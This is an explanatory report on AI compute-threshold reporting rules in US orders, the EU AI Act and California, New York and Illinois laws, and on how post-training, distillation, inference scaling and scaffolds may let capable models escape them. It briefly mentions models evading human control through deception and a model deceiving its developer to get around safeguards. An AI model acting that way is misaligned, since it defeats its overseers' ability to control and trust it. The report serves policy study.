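# Whether AI reporting rules will miss gains made by new methods of building AI

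## How reporting rules decide which AI work governments see

AI reporting rules are laws and government orders that require developers of artificial intelligence to tell a public authority about some of their work, such as plans for a large training project or the results of safety tests on a finished model. Developers make far more models than any office could examine, so each rule has a reporting trigger, a condition that determines which work developers must report. The best-known kind is the compute threshold, which requires a report when a model's training compute (the total number of arithmetic steps used to make it) exceeds a fixed amount.

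A compute threshold works as long as stronger models need more training compute. Developers still build larger models, but they have also found other ways to improve them. According to the summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2026), new techniques that raise performance after a model's initial training drove the latest gains. If a model can become much more capable without crossing the threshold, the government may not learn of it. How likely this is depends on how developers build models and how lawmakers design the reporting trigger.

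### Making and using a large model

A large model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the developer runs trillions of words and word fragments through the model. The model predicts each next fragment, and the training software keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Pre-training can occupy tens of thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests.

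Post-training is all the training after the initial training. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs.

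Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The model's parameters no longer change, but its answers can still improve if whoever runs it uses more computation on each one. The model usually runs inside a scaffold, software that supplies tools such as web search, stores notes as memory, writes the prompts and calls the model repeatedly until the task is complete. People who run benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, call this software a harness.

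The unit for all this work is the operation, one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a single addition or multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the unit is abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. A run of 10^25 operations is one order of magnitude, or ten times, smaller.

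### The four parts of a trigger

A reporting trigger has four parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold for that quantity, a time when the duty to report starts, and someone who must report. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had all four. It contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold.

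The order measured training by the number of integer or floating-point operations used, though it gave no method for counting them. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letter codes of DNA and proteins. Companies had to report planned training as well as training already under way, and "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model was enough to require a company to report. Its reports had to cover the security of the training process, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A separate rule applied to anyone with a very large computing cluster, regardless of how they used it.

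The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", and the two numbers were stand-ins for them. It defined such a model mostly by ability, as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Officials could not tell from a plan for a training run whether a model would have these abilities, so the order used operation counts until the Secretary of Commerce had worked out better technical conditions.

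Each part of a trigger can fail separately. Order 14110 would have covered a company that trained a giant model and never released it, because the duty to report began when the company planned the training. If the duty had begun at release, the company would not have had to report. But an early starting point doesn't help when a scaffold makes a modest model highly capable, because the operation count never reaches the threshold.

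President Trump's later order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, differs on all four parts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the quantity it uses is cyber capability, which agencies are to measure with a classified benchmark. The order lets those agencies set the threshold. Developers who take part give the government 30 days with a new model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the Service warns of a gap in coverage if major developers decline.

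### Why regulators chose training compute

Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its training compute grows. These patterns are called scaling laws. Models with lower error also tend to do better at practical tasks, so the number of operations used in training can roughly predict how capable a model will be.

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, although they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it correlates only loosely with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They argue that compute is still a practical measure for regulators. A developer can calculate it with little effort from the model's design or from records of chip use. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, and has strong reason to, since they estimate that the computation for a run of 10^26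 operations cost around $70 million at 2024 prices. An early estimate leaves time for precautions, such as guarding the model against theft during training. Afterwards, the cloud company that rented out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the training data or the architecture.

Compute thresholds are also hard to evade. A developer might shift a benchmark score without changing the model much, but with a given training method, it cannot cut the number of operations without losing capability. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms from reporting.

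Other measures come closer than computation to what governments care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on risk itself would be ideal in theory, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. It finds that tests of what a model can do track risk better than computation does, and recommends that companies rely mainly on these tests when deciding on safety measures. But such tests need an existing model, so a rule meant to reach a developer before training has little to go on except the planned computation.

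For that reason, Heim and Koessler want the threshold to work only as a first filter. A developer who crosses it would have to notify the regulator and examine the model closely, and the results of that examination, rather than the operation count, would determine which safeguards the model needs. They cite a precedent in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates, without anyone first having to show that it does harm.

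### The objection that the link is unstable

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. She cites the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, where the best daily result among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, also easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. This evidence is limited because it compares models by parameters rather than training operations, and a small model trained for a very long time can use many operations. Still, she traces much of the improvement to better data and better methods, such as fine-tuning on instructions and learning from the outputs of larger models, which add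 few operations or even save some.

She also objects that scaling laws forecast a model's error at predicting text, while regulators need to know when a dangerous ability will appear. She reports that skill at writing code has grown fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have grown erratically. So nobody could say what new abilities a model would have at 10^26 operations, and no government had explained why it chose that number. The threshold for models trained on biological data looked arbitrary too. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without any clear sign of greater risk, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

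Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year the regulator would look at the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures, with compute as at most one of them. The EU already defines poverty with a relative threshold, 60 per cent of median income, which moves as incomes do.

Heim and Koessler agree that better methods steadily lower the compute needed for a given ability, but they answer that the change is gradual and that governments can adjust the threshold. They differ with Hooker mainly over how much a model can gain outside pre-training. Both sides cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that such gains are equivalent to a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. Hooker treats this as a large gain that thresholds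 miss, while Heim and Koessler use the estimate to argue for a safety margin of about tenfold. They expected that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations of scaling.

Using the threshold as a first filter does not settle this, because it corrects only one kind of mistake. If the threshold catches a harmless model, closer examination clears it, though this takes time and money. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer examination, because the developer has no duty to report it. Hooker's objection is strongest for these missed models, and Heim and Koessler may have made them more common by advising regulators to count only pre-training compute. Their reasons were sensible in 2024. Scaling laws described pre-training, developers repeat fine-tuning too often for anyone to measure it each time, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the count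 (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model).

### Five ways to gain capability

That advice depended on pre-training remaining the main source of a model's ability, but developers have since put more of their effort elsewhere. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report, says that improvement increasingly comes from post-training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that heavy computation at the time of use could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. It also cautions that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation per task might not be able to make good use of most of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies distillation as another gap in compute thresholds.

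Five routes to greater capability, or to the use of it out of a government's sight, matter for whether a trigger holds:

- Post-training makes a model more capable by training it further after pre-training, through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.
- Inference scaling gets better results from a finished model by spending more computation on each task.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, so that the new model picks up abilities without a training run of the same size.
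- Scaffolds extend what a model can do by means of tools, memory, prompts and control loops, while its parameters stay as they are.
- Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, where it can do research, write software or run other systems whether or not a release ever follows.

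## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Executive Order 14110. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and take on extra safety duties. The Commission can also decide to impose those duties on an individual model below the threshold.

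### General-purpose models and the lower line of 10^23

The Act regulates models in two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other companies' products. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market, which the Act calls a provider, must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

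The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the whole EU market. Providers of these models must also test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

The Act gives no simple test for whether a model is general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that number because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters as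 a sign of generality. The Commission's eight example models have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The consultation draft had suggested a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its original sample, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

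The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and neither is one that can only play chess or model the weather. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of tasks. Only general-purpose models can enter the upper tier, so a model that works only with protein sequences would probably stay outside both tiers however many operations were used to train it. Order 14110, by contrast, had a special threshold for such models.

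### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Under the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve, much as Hooker's relative threshold would. The law also uses a fixed figure as a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, without requiring a test first, when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations.

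The page shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments to the Act. The threshold was still 10^25, though the Commission can change it. In May 2026, the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the July 2025 text, and there was no sign of a newer version by December.

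According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after the provider learns that it will. The duty can therefore arise at the planning stage, and under the Commission's guidelines a provider should estimate the total computation before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the Commission then. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the model's actual and expected computation throughout the model's life, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold. The notice states the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent.

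A provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and is strongly advised to add details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission also considers how far the operation count exceeds 10^25, so a provider presumably has an easier case for a model just over the threshold than for one at ten times that level. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because in the Commission's view a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk that its provider has to manage.

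The extra duties still apply while a provider contests them. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it says so, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Which computation counts

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, but the EU counts more. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the cumulative total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

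| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that directly changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training the larger model from which this one learns in distillation |
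| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that help only through the lessons researchers draw from them |

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the best 10. For the lower threshold of 10^23, a company must count only the computation that directly changes the parameters.

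Counting more than pre-training can decide whether a company has to report. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on generating private training data and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Its pre-training is under the threshold, but its EU total is 1.05 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission. The EU rule therefore covers post-training, as long as it uses a lot of computation. If the same developer got an equally good model from 5 × 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 and it would not have to notify the Commission.

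Distillation benefits most from the exceptions. A company that trains a small model on the private outputs of a large one must count the operations that produced those outputs, but not the operations that trained the large model. Say training the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations, producing the outputs took 1 × 10^24, and training the small model took 4 × 10^24. The small model's total would be 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

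Computation that customers use to run a finished model does not count toward the total because it is not training. A scaffold adds nothing to the total either. The Commission says its list of exceptions may change as technology develops.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained, and the Act does not specify when their changes make them responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the company's own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

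A company that modifies a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider under this test if it adds more than a third of that amount, or 1 × 10^25 operations. Because the base model is already in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model belongs there too, and the company must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce risks as the original developer had to. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the limit, and the rule is meant mainly for future ones.

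A company can do a lot of further training without reaching that limit. Typical fine-tuning, at about 1 per cent of the base model's training compute, would add 3 × 10^23 operations here, and even Heim and Koessler's 14 per cent case would add 4.2 × 10^24.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations, about 7 per cent of the computation used to train the base model, for reinforcement learning that rewards the model for finding and exploiting flaws in software. A thousand A100 chips could do this in under three months. Davidson and colleagues estimate gains of fivefold or more from improvements outside pre-training, though not all of these come from further training. With a fivefold gain, the model would perform in this field like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The company would have used only a fifth of the computation at which a company that modifies a model counts as its provider.

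The Commission made the limit proportional because training on a given amount of data takes more computation when a model has more parameters. A single fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. A third of the original computation corresponds roughly to running a third as much data through the model again. That is a fair measure of how much a company has retrained a model, but it doesn't measure well what the model has learned, since a small set of well-chosen tasks can matter more than a large body of ordinary text.

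The rule also gives an odd result when the base model's training compute is secret. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which for an upper-tier model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. So a company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to the same base model becomes a provider only if it cannot find out or estimate how much computation the base took.

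In principle, the European Commission could still treat a smaller modification as a new model, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. But the Commission's *General FAQ* reads more like a flat rule, saying that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" their changes use more than a third of the original computation. A company that relied on this answer would see no reason to report its cyberattack training.

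The original developer gets no such allowance. Whatever further training it does, before or after release, adds to the same model's total.

### Designation below the threshold

Designation is the Commission's power to place a model in the upper tier by decision. Article 51 puts any model with high-impact capabilities in that tier. But under the European Commission's guidelines, only the operation counts trigger a notice until the Commission adds benchmarks or other indicators to the rules. The counts are 10^25 for a new model and a third of the original model's count for a modified one. A provider whose new model stays below 10^25 has no duty to notify anyone, even if the model equals the best in the world. Designation is therefore the only practical route into the upper tier for a model that owes its strength to distillation, a scaffold or long computation at the time of use.

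The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports.

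Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria for a designation. Those listed in Recital 111 are the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. A European Commission question-and-answer document adds evaluations of the model's capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines a model's reach, the part of the test that has least to do with how the model was built.

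These criteria suit the cases that an operation count misses. A model trained with a total of 6 × 10^24 operations would fall below the threshold even if it worked for hours on a single task, used a browser and a code editor, and matched models with ten times its training compute. But its test results, autonomy and tools would all count in favor of designation.

However, the Commission has to notice the model first, and a company that the threshold misses gains nothing by coming forward with evidence. A company that the threshold catches by mistake has a strong reason to do so, because a successful argument relieves it of costly duties.

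The lower tier's rules give the Commission a way to find capable models below the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must keep records of their training and test results and hand them over on request, so officials who ask should be able to spot a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations that has remarkable scores. Free and open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from this duty. Anyone can download and test those, but outsiders may not try the scaffold or the amount of computation that brings out a model's full ability. According to the preamble, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or customers have begun to use it.

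The extra duties apply as soon as a model crosses 10^25 operations. If the Commission instead designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, they apply only from the day it informs the provider. Six months after that, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Commission appears not to have designated any model below the threshold by December 2026. News coverage of the Act's enforcement since the summer has mentioned no such decision, but this is weak evidence because the Commission could designate a model without publicity. A designation should appear in the list of upper-tier models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

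### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

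The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about the safety and security of models, evaluations by independent outsiders, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

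Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reports that companies with models in the upper tier received additional questions about their extra duties. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese firms, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Arab48 adds that a request does not in itself establish that a company broke the rules.

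By then the Commission was speaking more firmly. On 11 September a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and said that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later Euronews ran the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

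Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These drew less attention than other changes, but they may be the most useful for models below the threshold. An engineer who knows that a model with a modest operation count performs like a much larger one can now report it, even when the model's provider has no duty to do so.

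## California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the laws that copied it

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law written specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models, according to *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in the revoked Executive Order 14110 and ten times the European Union's. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same threshold and almost the same definitions. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

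Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024 (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). Baker Botts cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### The cumulative clause

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which the statute defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that works only with protein sequences would probably fall outside the law, as it would in the EU, and California has no separate threshold for biological data.

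Under the next paragraph of the statute, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. This closes a gap in Order 14110, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could have used that gap. Instead of training a larger model from scratch, it could keep training the one it had, in a second run that also stayed below the threshold. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it could have argued under the order that neither run reached 10^26. Under SB 53 the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

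California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have missed this model. It covered fine-tuned models only if the starting model was above 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25. Those conditions mattered little while fine-tuning added about 1 per cent to the count, but they matter a lot if a developer uses nearly as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

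A model can also cross the threshold after its release. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the updated version is a frontier model although the original was not.

Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and Villalobos thought fine-tuning was too common to count every time. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.15. Measured error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so only a drop of about 2 per cent or more reliably shows improvement. A 2 per cent drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or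 14.4 per cent more, which they rounded up to 15.

California has no such minimum. A model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 6 × 10^24 for fine-tuning totals 1.01 × 10^26 and crosses the threshold, while the 15 per cent rule would ignore the fine-tuning. California's version is simpler, and it avoids a weakness in the derivation of the 15 per cent rule, which relies on a scaling law for general training on text. That law gives little information about what a small amount of reinforcement learning aimed at one skill can do.

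### Training someone else's model

The clause works well when one company does all the training, but it is less clear when a company builds on another's work. Suppose a company downloads an open model whose maker used 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses 6 × 10^25 more on its own reinforcement learning. The resulting model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model, because the clause refers to "a preceding foundation model" and does not require the company to have made it.

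However, the law places its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the amount of computing power specified in the definition of a frontier model to train it. The company itself has used only 6 × 10^25 operations.

If only the company's own operations count, it is not a frontier developer. The phrase "the person has used" supports this reading. So does the structure of the sentence, because the person must already have trained a frontier model, and the extra condition would do little if the model's total were enough to satisfy it. This reading also avoids the absurd result that a hobbyist who spent 10^21 operations fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 would become a frontier developer and have to publish a report before sharing the result. But the maker of the open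 model that the company started from used 5 × 10^25 operations and had no part in the reinforcement learning, so it is not a frontier developer either, and nobody would have to report on the resulting frontier model.

If the model's total matters, the company is a frontier developer. The condition refers to the technical specifications of a frontier model, which include the cumulative clause, and that clause counts the original run. The extra condition would still have a purpose. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so without the words "intends to use", it might not reach a company whose training run is still under way.

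The own-operations reading fits the wording better, but the total reading better fits the purpose of the cumulative clause. A company that wanted to avoid the law would argue for the own-operations reading. Under the EU's one-third rule, the company clearly becomes the provider of the new model, because it has added 120 per cent of the base model's training compute. In California, it would clearly be a frontier developer only if it added 10^26 operations of its own.

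### Reusing and expanding models

Pistillo and Villalobos also examine ways to get more from the same number of training operations by reusing existing models. Besides distillation, they discuss kickstarting, in which trained models demonstrate a task to a new model, which may surpass them. In one experiment, a kickstarted model matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the training steps. They also discuss reincarnation, which uses previously trained models to speed up reinforcement learning. It cut the computation needed to match the earlier model by a factor of 10 to 15, and the computation needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5.

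Suppose a company has a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses it to teach a new model, whose own training takes 4 × 10^25. Because the company has not modified the old model, the operations used to train it probably do not count toward the new one. The new model's total is then 4 × 10^25, well below the threshold. If teaching cuts the operations needed to a third, the new model would perform like one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26. If the company had instead continued training the old model's parameters, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26. The count therefore depends on whether the company copies the old model's parameters or only uses its behavior to train the new one. The European Commission makes much the same distinction.

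Pistillo and Villalobos would cover a reused model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten for reused models. Their evidence for a tenfold saving in computation is thin. They acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure such savings, and the kickstarting and reincarnation results come from reinforcement learning, not from general-purpose models near 10^26 operations.

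The other route is expansion, in which a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The first run and the expansion may each use fewer operations than the threshold while their total exceeds it. The total may also stay below the threshold even though the model performs like one trained above it.

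SB 53 counts the compute used for both a model's original training and later "material modifications". The law does not define that term, but adding parameters and training them appears to qualify, so a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and expanded with another 5 × 10^25 would total 1.1 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. The law does not adjust for the training compute that expansion saves, which ranged from 20 to 76 per cent in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. At a 50 per cent saving, an expanded model with a total of 6 × 10^25 operations would match one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 but fall below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The cautious figure relies on the 76 per cent saving, which came from an image model. The same method saved about 39 and 60 per cent on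 two small language models.

### Computation at the time of use, and scaffolds

The cumulative clause counts operations used to train and modify the model, but not those that customers or the developer spend running the finished model, however many they use on a single task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation can make up for about 100 times less training compute, after which the gains usually level off. If that is right, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run this way could perform like one at California's threshold. Running a model this way is expensive, which limits how widely a company could offer it, but a company with a few valuable tasks might accept the cost.

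A scaffold doesn't add to the count either, unless the developer also trains the model to use it. SB 1047 went slightly further, with a category for copies of a covered model combined with other software, but it would not have covered a scaffold around a model below the threshold.

In May 2024, a draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the number of operations needed to qualify would have fallen without new legislation. This would have helped with reuse and expansion, but developers would have found it harder to know in advance whether the law applied. The final version of the bill left out this test, as did SB 53.

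### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used different definitions from California's law. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the version the legislature first passed combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million, and also covered some distilled models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law.

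New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word as California does, including the cumulative clause and the phrase "has used, or intends to use". The same uncertainty therefore applies to companies that train someone else's model. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, so the small-modifier problem is less serious there.

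The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, keeps California's definition of a frontier model but changes that of a frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model "using computing power" that reaches the level in the definition of such a model. The act drops the words "the person has used", which makes it easier to argue that the threshold applies to the model's total computing power. But "using computing power" could still refer only to the company's own training, so the company with 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning could argue in Illinois too that it falls below the threshold. The act also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents with foundation models below the threshold.

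### Duties before and after deployment

All three laws place extra duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but some of its duties begin only when it deploys a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include using the model inside the company or giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation.

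| Duty | Who | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| File a statement naming the company, its owners and its contacts (New York and Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | Regardless of deployment; from 2028 in Illinois |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
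| Publish a transparency report on a model | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | Same as above |

Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not they deploy the model.

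Unlike Order 14110 and the EU's rules, no law in the table requires a company to announce a training run. New York and Illinois require a statement before development, but it identifies the company, not its models. A large jump in ability during reinforcement learning does not count as an incident. A government learns about an unreleased model from an incident report only if something has already gone wrong, such as a death that follows a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

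Gains from post-training after release may also go unreported. A developer must publish a new transparency report only when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and under the New York and Illinois laws, each large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A company could add a lot of reinforcement learning to a model already above the threshold and publish nothing new if its own criteria didn't count the change as substantial.

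The transparency report must cover the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. It does not have to include the number of operations used in training, so a developer that believes its total is 9 × 10^25 can leave the public and the state with no figure to check.

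## Measuring the training compute of GPT-5, and checking a developer's figure

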